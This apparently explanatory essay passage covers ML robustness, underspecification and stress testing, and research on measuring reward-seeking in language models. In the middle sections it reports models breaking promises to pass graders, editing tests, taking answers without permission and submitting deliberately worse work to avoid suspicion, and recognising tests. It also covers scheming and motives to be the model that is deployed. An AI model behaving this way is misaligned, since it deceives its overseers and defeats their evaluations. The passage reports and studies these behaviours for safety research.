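*Adversarial inputs* are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, often so slightly that people can't see the change. One method can change an image classifier's output by altering a single pixel. Another image looked exactly like a horse, but a model classified it as a dog. If all inputs with similar pixels counted as nearby, hardly any classifier would give safe answers.

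Vandenburgh argues that a model's safety depends on whether attacks are likely where people use it. It doesn't have to withstand every possible attack, because people can't do so either. A zoo could fool its visitors by painting mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. Similarly, if a hospital can protect its X-rays from tampering, the possibility of an attack need not prevent its doctors from gaining knowledge from the model. Attacks are more likely on systems that detect automated social media accounts, because anyone can post and the owners of those accounts want to avoid detection.

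This seems right about knowledge, but a developer deciding what to fix also has to consider how much harm an error would do. The safety condition covers only how easily the error could happen. Buijsman mentions an experiment in which a few pieces of black and white tape made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Even if such tape is so rare that a car's reading of an ordinary stop sign is safe in the philosophers' sense, a single error could kill someone.

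### Whether the model itself can know

The knowledge discussed so far belongs to people who rely on a model. On the usual view, the model itself would need beliefs to know anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs, but holds that people can still judge whether a model's statements have adequate support. If a model without access to tracking data states that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the statement is unjustified whether or not the model believes it, and even if the package arrives that day.

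Other philosophers regard the question as open. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, dispute the common argument that language models have no beliefs because they only predict the next word. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, yet people keep track of the truth about some things because it is useful. A language model might likewise keep track of which statements are true because this helps it predict text.

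They propose four standards for deciding whether some pattern inside a model counts as a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, the pattern should usually match the truth.
- *Coherence*: the pattern should respect logic and should not depend on wording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
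- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the pattern should work across subjects, from the location of cities to the size of numbers.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the pattern when it produces its output. If researchers alter the pattern so that a truth looks like a falsehood, the model's answers should get worse in the corresponding way.

No single standard is enough. Researchers can test accuracy only on well-established facts, where "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online". Early truth probes seemed accurate, but when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

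Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent set of beliefs can't include both. However, many properties other than truth also roughly obey logic, such as being believed by most people in some part of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, because the pattern for truth sometimes differs even between closely related kinds of statement.

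A pattern that met all four standards would be a good candidate for a belief, but not necessarily for knowledge. Suppose a language model learned the date of an obscure treaty from a single website that gets most dates wrong but happens to have this one right. The model might represent the true date consistently and use it in its answers. But it could easily have picked up a false date in the same way, so the belief would be unsafe. To know the date, the model would also need to have learned it in a way that doesn't easily lead to false dates.

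### Correct actions with wrong explanations

When a language model gives a wrong explanation for a successful choice, the success may look like luck. Chacón Sartori (2026) draws this conclusion in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* from an experiment with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. The model had to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. In each round, it received a few hardware measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was slowing the program, chose an instruction and received the result.

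The chosen instruction improved the outcome 72% of the time, but the measurements supported the model's hypothesis only 41% of the time. So in at least 31% of cases, the instruction helped even though the measurements didn't support the hypothesis. For one program, the model proposed processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed, so the speed-up must have had some other cause.

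Chacón Sartori compares such successes to Gettier cases and calls them epistemic luck. But Smith's belief about the ten coins was lucky because he inferred it from a falsehood. The compiler case has the same structure only if the model chose the instruction because of its hypothesis. Chacón Sartori also argues that language models' actions are not properly based on their explanations. If he is right, the action had some other basis, and a false explanation doesn't show that this basis was bad.

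He suggests that this other basis is the decades of advice on compilers in the model's training text, much of it sound, and that the model's actions succeed because they follow this advice. This also counts against luck, because choices that follow sound advice don't succeed by accident. He acknowledges that some human experts reliably act well and can't explain how, and he cites psychological research in which people gave false reasons for their own choices. Such people may still choose well. He contrasts experts who offer no explanation with the model, which gives fluent but misleading ones, but that is a fault in the explanations and not in the actions.

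The 41% is also somewhat uncertain. The available measurements could be too coarse to confirm a correct hypothesis, and a hypothesis could appear correct because a measurement happened to move in the right direction. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points, which would still leave a gap between actions and explanations.

Better evidence of luck comes from a smaller test in which he varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. On average, its actions succeeded 33.3% of the time with five rounds of history and 20% with ten. On one program the rate fell from 50% to zero, while on another it rose from zero to 40%. Each program had only ten rounds, so some of these differences may be noise. But if a small change in the history often turns success into failure, the model could easily have failed where it succeeded. It would also help to know how often an instruction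 chosen at random would have worked.

Correct explanations don't guarantee good actions either. In a second experiment, the model adjusted the training of a small image classifier and could see directly how well the training was going. Measurements confirmed 90% of its hypotheses, but only 60% of its actions helped.

A wrong explanation still does harm if people rely on it. A programmer who believed the explanation about cache misses might use the same instruction wherever cache misses are a problem, and find that it doesn't help. The explanation implies that the instruction helps with cache misses in general, which is false even though using it worked in the original case.

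The same is true of the bird models. Suppose each labels a gull correctly and outputs an explanation that cites the gull's feet, but the background model used the water and the bird model used the beak. Both explanations are false, but only the background model would still output "gull" whenever someone replaced the gull with a warbler.

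## Testing on inputs where the two concepts disagree

A held-out test can't rank the background model against the bird model, since both are 95% accurate on ordinary photographs of gulls and warblers. Photographs of warblers by the water can. A developer who suspects that a model has learned an alternative concept can test for it in three steps:

1. State the alternative precisely enough to work out its answer on any input.
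2. Find or make separating inputs, on which that answer differs from the intended one.
3. Give the model those inputs and check which concept predicts its answers better.

A bracket classifier might check whether the brackets nest, or it might only count them. Swapping the second and fourth characters of "(())" gives "())(", which still has two brackets of each kind but no longer nests. A model that accepts both strings behaves as the counting rule predicts, and one that accepts only the original behaves as the nesting rule predicts.

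Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, makes it clear why more held-out accuracy can't do this work. Let $I$ be the hypothesis that the model follows the intended concept, $A$ the hypothesis that it follows the alternative, and $r$ its answer to some test input. Then:

$\frac{\Pr(I \mid r)}{\Pr(A \mid r)} = \frac{\Pr(I)}{\Pr(A)} \times \frac{\Pr(r \mid I)}{\Pr(r \mid A)}$

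When the two concepts agree on an input, the model's answer is equally likely whichever concept it follows, provided it slips equally often in both cases. Testing more inputs of this kind therefore doesn't change the odds that the model follows the intended concept. When the concepts disagree, the answer does change the odds. If the model departs from its own rule 5% of the time, the intended answer is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely when the model follows the intended concept as when it follows the alternative.

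A held-out test may contain inputs where the two concepts disagree, but if they are rare, failing on all of them hardly lowers the model's average score.

Wrong answers on separating inputs can have other causes. A classifier might accept "())(" only because its training data contained no strings ending with an opening bracket. The developer can check for this by also testing equally unusual strings on which the rules agree, such as ")))(", which both reject. A model that rejects this string but accepts "())(" is more likely to be counting brackets than failing on unfamiliar input. The test is also more informative if the alternative rule predicts one particular wrong answer. When Mishra and colleagues shuffled the options in their mathematics questions, their model kept choosing A, whereas a model that had merely lost its mathematical ability would have spread its errors over the wrong options.

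### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests into stratified, shifted and contrastive tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have since used such tests in many fields, including medical imaging, clinical prediction and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

A *stratified* test scores different parts of a dataset separately. Fairness researchers, for example, split photographs of people by skin type, and others split patients by subpopulation or texts by topic. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right. It could have got 931 of 950 images of light skin right and 19 of 50 images of dark skin, which is 98% for one group and 38% for the other. But a stratified test only helps if someone thinks of the right grouping and the data already contain inputs on which the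 two concepts disagree. If Li and colleagues had split their held-out brackets by length, for example, the counting model would still have been perfect at every length. A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the model uses the wrong concept, because the images in one group may be harder.

A *shifted* test uses data from a different distribution, as when D'Amour and colleagues pixelated the ImageNet photographs. It can reveal a problem nobody has identified, but a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model lost an ability or had learned the wrong concept. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that an average can hide finer patterns. Some shifts even favour the wrong concept. On photographs from a coast where every gull is on water and every warbler on land, the background model would score 100% and the bird model 95%.

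A *contrastive* test changes one thing in an input and compares the model's outputs before and after. In Vandenburgh's Covid example, a developer could crop the space above the patient's shoulders, leave the lungs untouched, and see whether the diagnosis changes. This comes closest to testing a single alternative, but it can miss a model that uses both the lungs and the framing. If a patient's lungs are badly affected, the model may still output "Covid" after the crop, even though the framing would have changed its answer for a patient with milder signs. The model may also respond to traces left by the editing. And the test doesn't measure how often such inputs will turn up in use, which a shifted test with well-chosen data can.

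### When nobody has named the alternative

Cropping X-rays helps only a developer who already suspects the framing. Retraining with different seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, can show that a pipeline doesn't determine which rule a model learns, even if nobody has guessed the alternatives. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* describes another method, by Hinns and colleagues, which compares explanations of several models from the same pipeline. If the models have similar scores but their explanations contain different features, more than one rule probably fits the data. Neither method identifies the model that follows the intended rule, and both can miss an alternative that every training run learns.

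*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that searches for alternatives during training. It needs a labelled training set and some unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the model. For example, the labelled photographs might show every gull on water and every warbler on land, while the unlabelled set contains 1,000 photographs from a reserve, with 250 of each combination of bird and background.

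The network has a shared body and several *heads*, which are separate output layers that each give their own label. Training pushes every head to fit the labelled photographs, so all of them end up with rules that are correct there. At the same time, it pushes the heads apart on the unlabelled photographs by lowering the *mutual information* between their outputs, a measure of how much one head's label reveals about another's. For heads that give labels $a$ and $b$ with joint probability $p(a,b)$, it is:

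$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$

If both heads use the background, they agree on all 1,000 photographs and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one head uses the background and the other the bird, they agree on 500 photographs and disagree on 500. Knowing one head's label then reveals nothing about the other's, so the mutual information is zero. The mutual information would also be zero if one head labelled every unlabelled photograph "gull". To prevent this, the training objective includes a term that keeps each head's share of "gull" and "warbler" labels close to an expected proportion.

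After the "diversify" stage, someone disambiguates by labelling a few of the unlabelled photographs, and the developer keeps the head that best matches those labels. It makes sense to pick photographs on which the heads disagree, because labels for the others can't favour either head. If one of two heads follows the intended rule without error, one such photograph is enough to choose between them.

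In Lee, Yao and Finn's experiments, DivDis substantially improved performance on highly underspecified datasets, and its heads learned meaningful complementary features by themselves. The researchers describe these as different possible meanings of the labels. The developer no longer has to name the alternative concept in advance, but the unlabelled data must still contain inputs on which the concepts disagree. If those photographs also never show warblers on water, a head that has learned the bird and a head that has learned the background will give the same answers on all of them. The heads may also differ over something irrelevant, such as brightness, without any of them learning the intended rule. The few labels also have to be correct. With the diamond and the hacked camera, there might be unlabelled scenarios that separate the two concepts, but no one could label them.

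Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, addressed the same problem for an agent. They observe that an AI will select the simplest goal compatible with its training data, even if nobody intended that goal. Their agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is meant to notice that its goal is underdefined and extend it correctly to new situations. They report that ACE solves the CoinRun challenge, in which Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the coin, and they regard this as an important step towards solving alignment.

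The result shows that an agent trained on ambiguous rewards can still learn the intended goal. But "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards in the original levels, so something other than the rewards must lead an algorithm to choose the coin. That isn't hard to arrange in CoinRun, because the levels contain few things an agent could pursue and a coin is more distinctive than a wall. Armstrong and colleagues call the game a simplified example. A language model trained on thousands of tasks has far more candidate goals, and some of them concern the training process.

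### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often an automated process, scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates these two motives. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A reward-seeker resembles the evaluation simulator, which gives the answers its evaluator would accept, except that a reward-seeker may behave this way in everything it does.

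Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A game-playing agent steered a boat in circles to collect points. It was hacking its reward, but it could not have been seeking a grader's approval because it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a language model might notice that it could cheat on a programming task, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and write an honest program. Its output would look the same as that of a model that never considered cheating.

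As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two motives lead to the same outputs. Højmark and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed what the models believed about the grader, using *synthetic document finetuning*. This method trains a model further on made-up texts, such as memos, style guides and news articles, that treat some claim as fact. A typical pair of beliefs was that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to programs with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer the longer for-loops. Each belief came with about 4,600 documents, or some 10 million tokens. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer. If they had also described how AI models respond, a model might have imitated that response without being motivated by the grader's scores.

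If the researchers had put these claims in the prompt, a model might not have treated them as true, because some are implausible, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership has a policy on for-loops. A capable model might also have inferred from the claims that it was being tested.

In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described the preferences of only one party at a time, which gave misleading results. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law favours comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help its users might treat the grader's preferences as evidence of what users want. The researchers removed this ambiguity by always describing the grader and the other party as having opposite preferences.

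They then trained a second copy of each model on documents with the preferences swapped. Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often a copy's programs have feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies on a log-odds scale, where $\text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$

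A positive value means that the grader's preference had more influence than the other party's. A model's original tendency to use comprehensions affects both copies, so it can't produce a gap by itself. The log-odds scale matters for features that start out very rare or very common, because their rates can't move far in one direction.

### Trying the method on models with known motives

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed.

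The method also worked on three other sets of programming tasks, except that the version trained to please users favoured the grader slightly over users on all three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, which was the least effective, and note that gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader beforehand. The training did move it towards users. This explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that the method is better at comparing versions of one model than at establishing whom a single model aims to please.

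Højmark and colleagues also gave the method a more independent trial on two further models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded these models for programs that passed certain tests, and the models had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, and their own documents never mentioned such tricks. Averaged over the grader's three opponents (users, leadership and European law), the gap in the use of comprehensions was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi.

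### Promises kept and broken by o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run trained only for capabilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features of programming style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the average gap moved towards the grader whichever party opposed it. The gap changed comparatively little when two other parties opposed each other, such as users and the leadership, which is evidence against later checkpoints simply being better at absorbing documents of any kind. The shift towards the grader was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task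 about promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other sets.

A preference for for-loops is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then couldn't finish its programming task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

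| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader's supposed preference about doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. In a second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, the preference again had a much stronger effect on the late checkpoint than on the early one.

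The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. Only learning the opposite changed its behaviour much. The simplest reading is that it had already assumed the grader rewards finishing the task. In one transcript, it recalled the leadership's view that breaking a commitment counts as failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests that an honest refusal would fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

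The method has weaknesses. Texts about the grader may have been more convincing than texts about the leadership. That would bias any single measurement, but it can't easily explain a change between checkpoints, since all of them were fine-tuned on the same texts. Fine-tuning may also have altered more than the intended beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly before and after. Models that could repeat the new claims when questioned didn't always recall them during a task. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of one model.

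*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a student project to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have avoided reward-seeking because its training differed from o3's. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the model did not learn what the documents said. The student project therefore does not establish how common the effect is, and it does not undermine the result for o3.

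### Adding separating examples to training

Once a developer has found inputs on which the concepts disagree, they can train the model on them. This works well in small environments. Langosco and colleagues made goal misgeneralisation much rarer in CoinRun by moving the coin in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin at a random place in the last fifth of every level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. So the examples that separate the concepts don't have to cover every position that will come up later.

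The reason is visible in a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which researchers now apply to reinforcement learning. Suppose that training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to the reward it earns. Let $z$ be 1 for attempts that have some trait and 0 for the rest, let $w$ be the reward, and write a bar for an average. If the attempts don't otherwise change, the trait's share changes in one round by:

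$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.44, and the covariance between such reasoning and reward is 0.032. The share of attempts with such reasoning therefore rises by 0.032/0.44, or about 7 points, to 27%, even though the grader never rewarded the reasoning itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated the effect in a simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that didn't affect the reward became more common if it correlated positively with quality and less common if it correlated negatively. If no action displayed the trait, training couldn't change how common it was.

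In levels with the coin in the middle, a model that follows "go right" misses the reward, so the covariance of "go right" with reward turns negative and the behaviour disappears. Reward-seeking is much harder to eliminate this way, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will also do what the grader rewards on any new examples the developer adds. Højmark and colleagues conclude that broadening the training data may not be enough to remove reward-seeking.

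More varied training could even encourage reward seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

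As a rough illustration, a budget of a million attempts gives ten environments 100,000 attempts each, but gives 1,000 environments only 1,000 each. A trick that works in only one environment therefore gets a hundredth of the practice with 1,000 environments, while a habit that carries over between environments, such as working out what the grader rewards, still benefits from all million attempts.

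*Physics of RL* analyses a simple mathematical model in which each attempt either involves reward-seeking or relies on a local skill. Both can improve with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. With one environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts ahead and the local skill doesn't improve too fast, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to overtake the local skill. Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. Under those conditions, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, given enough environments.

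The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that attempts divide strictly into two types and that getting better at a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way. One commenter objects that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, because a model that can predict exactly what the grader will reward must still be able to write the program. Reasoning about the grader could therefore be extra work with little benefit.

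The prediction is consistent with the success in CoinRun. Moving the coin also favours a strategy that works across more levels, and there the more general strategy happened to be the intended one. "Do what the user wants" is also a general strategy, so it would benefit from variety too. Whether it spreads faster than reward-seeking depends partly on the quality of the grading. If the grader sometimes rewards work that users wouldn't accept, reward-seeking gets more reward than doing what the user wants. If it never does, variety alone gives no reason to expect one strategy over the other, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn and which the model already tended towards. Researchers can use the framework to measure these pressures, but it doesn't show that varied training has already turned any particular commercial model into a reward-seeker.

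Examples that separate the intended concept from an alternative work best when the alternative loses reward on them. Correcting the grader's mistakes probably helps more against reward-seeking, since each mistake the model can exploit gives reward-seeking an advantage.

### Alternatives that a test doesn't separate

Passing a separating test is evidence only against the alternatives that would have failed it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, for example, the agent's behaviour fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", and the researchers needed new levels to tell these apart. As with Goodman's emeralds, testing can never eliminate every alternative, so a developer has to judge which are plausible enough to test.

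That judgement can be too narrow even for a well-studied alternative. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously a wider family of motives that would do well in training. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, while another model might want to be the version that its developers keep and deploy. Both would behave well in most training episodes, but they could behave differently when a high score now would make the developers suspicious later. According to Redwood Research, some of these other motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking, and they carry different risks.

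Højmark and colleagues' method compares only the parties the researchers name. If a model follows the leadership over the grader, it may still give more weight to something the documents never mentioned, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. The model might also behave differently in conversation than in programming, and the researchers restrict their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

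### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bracket classifier, a capable language model may recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave differently from how it would in use. Højmark and colleagues observed this when they stated the grader's preferences in the prompt. One model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another suspected that the stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its program in the users' style. Someone who saw only these choices would have counted all three as evidence for the intended motive, but in at least the first case, the model's reasoning was evidence against that motive.

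These transcripts were selected, so they show that this happens but not how often. Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking measured something related, which is how often models reason about graders at all. The early and late o3 checkpoints did so explicitly in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so a developer who relied on the written reasoning alone would have missed some of those actions.

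Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic has found signs of such reasoning inside its models too. During the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that weren't, and this distinction became stronger during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was influencing its behaviour.

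Models may also act on a guess about how their behaviour will look. Anthropic's Claude Mythos once obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Training against bad behaviour doesn't remove this difficulty, because a model can learn when developers are likely to check for it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models out of *scheming*, which means pretending to share the developers' aims while pursuing others. In the same research, the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. Højmark and colleagues see this as preliminary support for the worry that a model may learn what its graders want in a particular setting while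 its preferences stay the same.

A model that intends to help will behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But a reward-seeker would also behave well in a test it recognised, so good behaviour in that test doesn't show which of the two motives a model has. The developer needs a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or one that works even if the model is trying to please.

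Fine-tuning a model to change its beliefs is an attempt at such a test, because the prompt contains no sign of the conflict between grader and user. Højmark and colleagues searched all the transcripts from their experiments and found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted beliefs. They are unsure whether this will last. A more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide the preferences the test was supposed to reveal.

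## Predicting new behaviour from a model's internals

When a model may recognise that it is being tested, a developer could examine its internals instead. The counting model and the nesting model give the same answer to "(())", but they compute it differently. If that difference is visible in their internal activity, a developer could learn which rule a model follows before trying any separating input. This would help most where nobody knows the separating inputs or nobody can label them.

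Li and colleagues tried this with their 270 bracket classifiers. They used the models' activity on strings like those in the training set to predict the models' answers to separating strings, then checked the predictions against the actual answers.

### Three kinds of bracket classifier

The classifiers are small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*. At each position in a text, a head assigns weights to the positions read so far. These weights add up to 1 and set how much information the head takes from each position. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. They trained 15 models with different random seeds for each of the 18 combinations,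 and every model scored at least 99% on held-out strings.

They then gave each model 1,000 separating strings, which the nesting rule rejects and the counting rule accepts. The models fell into three clusters. One roughly matched the nesting rule, another roughly matched the counting rule, and models in the third accepted exactly the strings that began with an opening bracket. The match to the counting rule was often exact, with 66 models accepting every string. The match to the nesting rule was usually approximate. Of the 28 models that rejected at least 90% of the strings, only three rejected them all.

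The models in the third cluster can't have used the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because it would accept all the properly nested strings and about half of the others, which makes it only about 75% accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a group of connected units that the model needed early in training and later learned to override, but only on familiar strings. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier matched the first-bracket rule's accuracy on the separating strings. The rule survived to the end of training in 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay and in no other models, which fits the idea that weight decay removes leftover circuits. A circuit like this can determine the model's answers to new inputs without detectably affecting its results on a held-out test.

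Depth strongly affected which rule a model learned, while the number of heads per layer made no significant difference. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards the counting rule but two-layer models towards the nesting rule. Which rule is simpler for a network therefore seems to depend on the network, so a developer can't assume that weight decay will favour the rule that looks simpler when written down.

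### Heads that track nesting

To predict which models would nest, Li and colleagues looked for heads that respond to violations of nesting. A position $j$ is a violation if the number of closing brackets up to that point, $c(j)$, exceeds the number of opening brackets, $o(j)$. In the string "()))", the last two positions are violations.

The classifier gives its verdict at a marker after the last bracket. Write $a(j)$ for the weight that a head gives to position $j$ when the network processes this marker. The head *tracks violations* on a string if there is some threshold $t$ for which

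$a(j) \geq t$ exactly when $o(j) < c(j)$,

or if the same holds with violations and non-violations exchanged. For example, a head that gives the four brackets of "()))" the weights 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40 tracks violations, because any threshold between 0.10 and 0.35 separates the two groups. A *hierarchical head* does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Many of the rejected strings in the training data do, so a developer can find such heads without using a separating input.

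The location of violations has no obvious use in a model that only counts, so a hierarchical head suggests that a model checks nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the separating strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head. Earlier research found that a transformer can check nesting while spreading its attention almost evenly, which may explain the other 32%. A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a model checks nesting, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it only counts.

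Li and colleagues also predicted which of the models they had set aside would nest, and scored the predictions by AUROC.

| Basis for the prediction | Random models set aside | A whole training setting set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone gave the best forecast when the predictor had data on other models with the same settings. When its data included no models with that combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but evidence from the model's internals still helped.

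The researchers repeated the analysis on 79 six-layer language models that turn statements into questions, trained in the same way as those of Qin and colleagues. They looked for a head in the first three layers that, just before the question begins, gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary verb on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly applied the main-auxiliary rule to separating sentences, and of all the models that did so, 85% had the head. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head is a useful sign that a model follows the rule, but about two-thirds of all the models followed it.

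### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A hierarchical head might help check nesting, or it might only accompany the parts of the model that do. To find out, Li and colleagues used *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They made every head spread its attention evenly and tested the models again.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always give more weight to violations. Models with these heads rejected fewer of the separating strings after ablation, as expected if the heads help to check nesting. *Sign-matching* heads give more weight to violations only when the string ends on one, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. Models with these heads rejected more of the separating strings after ablation. Sign-matching heads correlated with nesting across the population of models but suppressed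 it within individual models. Ablating one head at a time produced the same pattern.

This result concerns heads sorted by their behaviour on separating strings. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on separating ones. A developer with only familiar strings could have used the heads to predict the rule but could not have identified the heads that suppress it. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on separating sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

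Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on separating strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that models may contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but fail on new ones. If so, a part of the network can look unimportant in an experiment on familiar inputs even though the model depends on it on other inputs.

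People often demand that a model be right for the right reasons, which can mean either that it follows the intended rule or that the parts of the network a researcher has identified carry out that rule. A developer who wants to know whether a correct answer to "(())" was lucky only needs to know whether the model follows the intended rule. A nesting model with a sign-matching head will still reject ")(" as long as the rest of the network outweighs that head. Similarly, the model that computed $z = x + 0.3xy$ gave correct answers while using an irrelevant number.

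Understanding why sign-matching heads accompany nesting would still help researchers predict when that correlation will fail. The correlation between heads and rules may not hold in other kinds of models, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 in the table suggests that it had already weakened across training settings.

### Checking whether a model still uses its usual method

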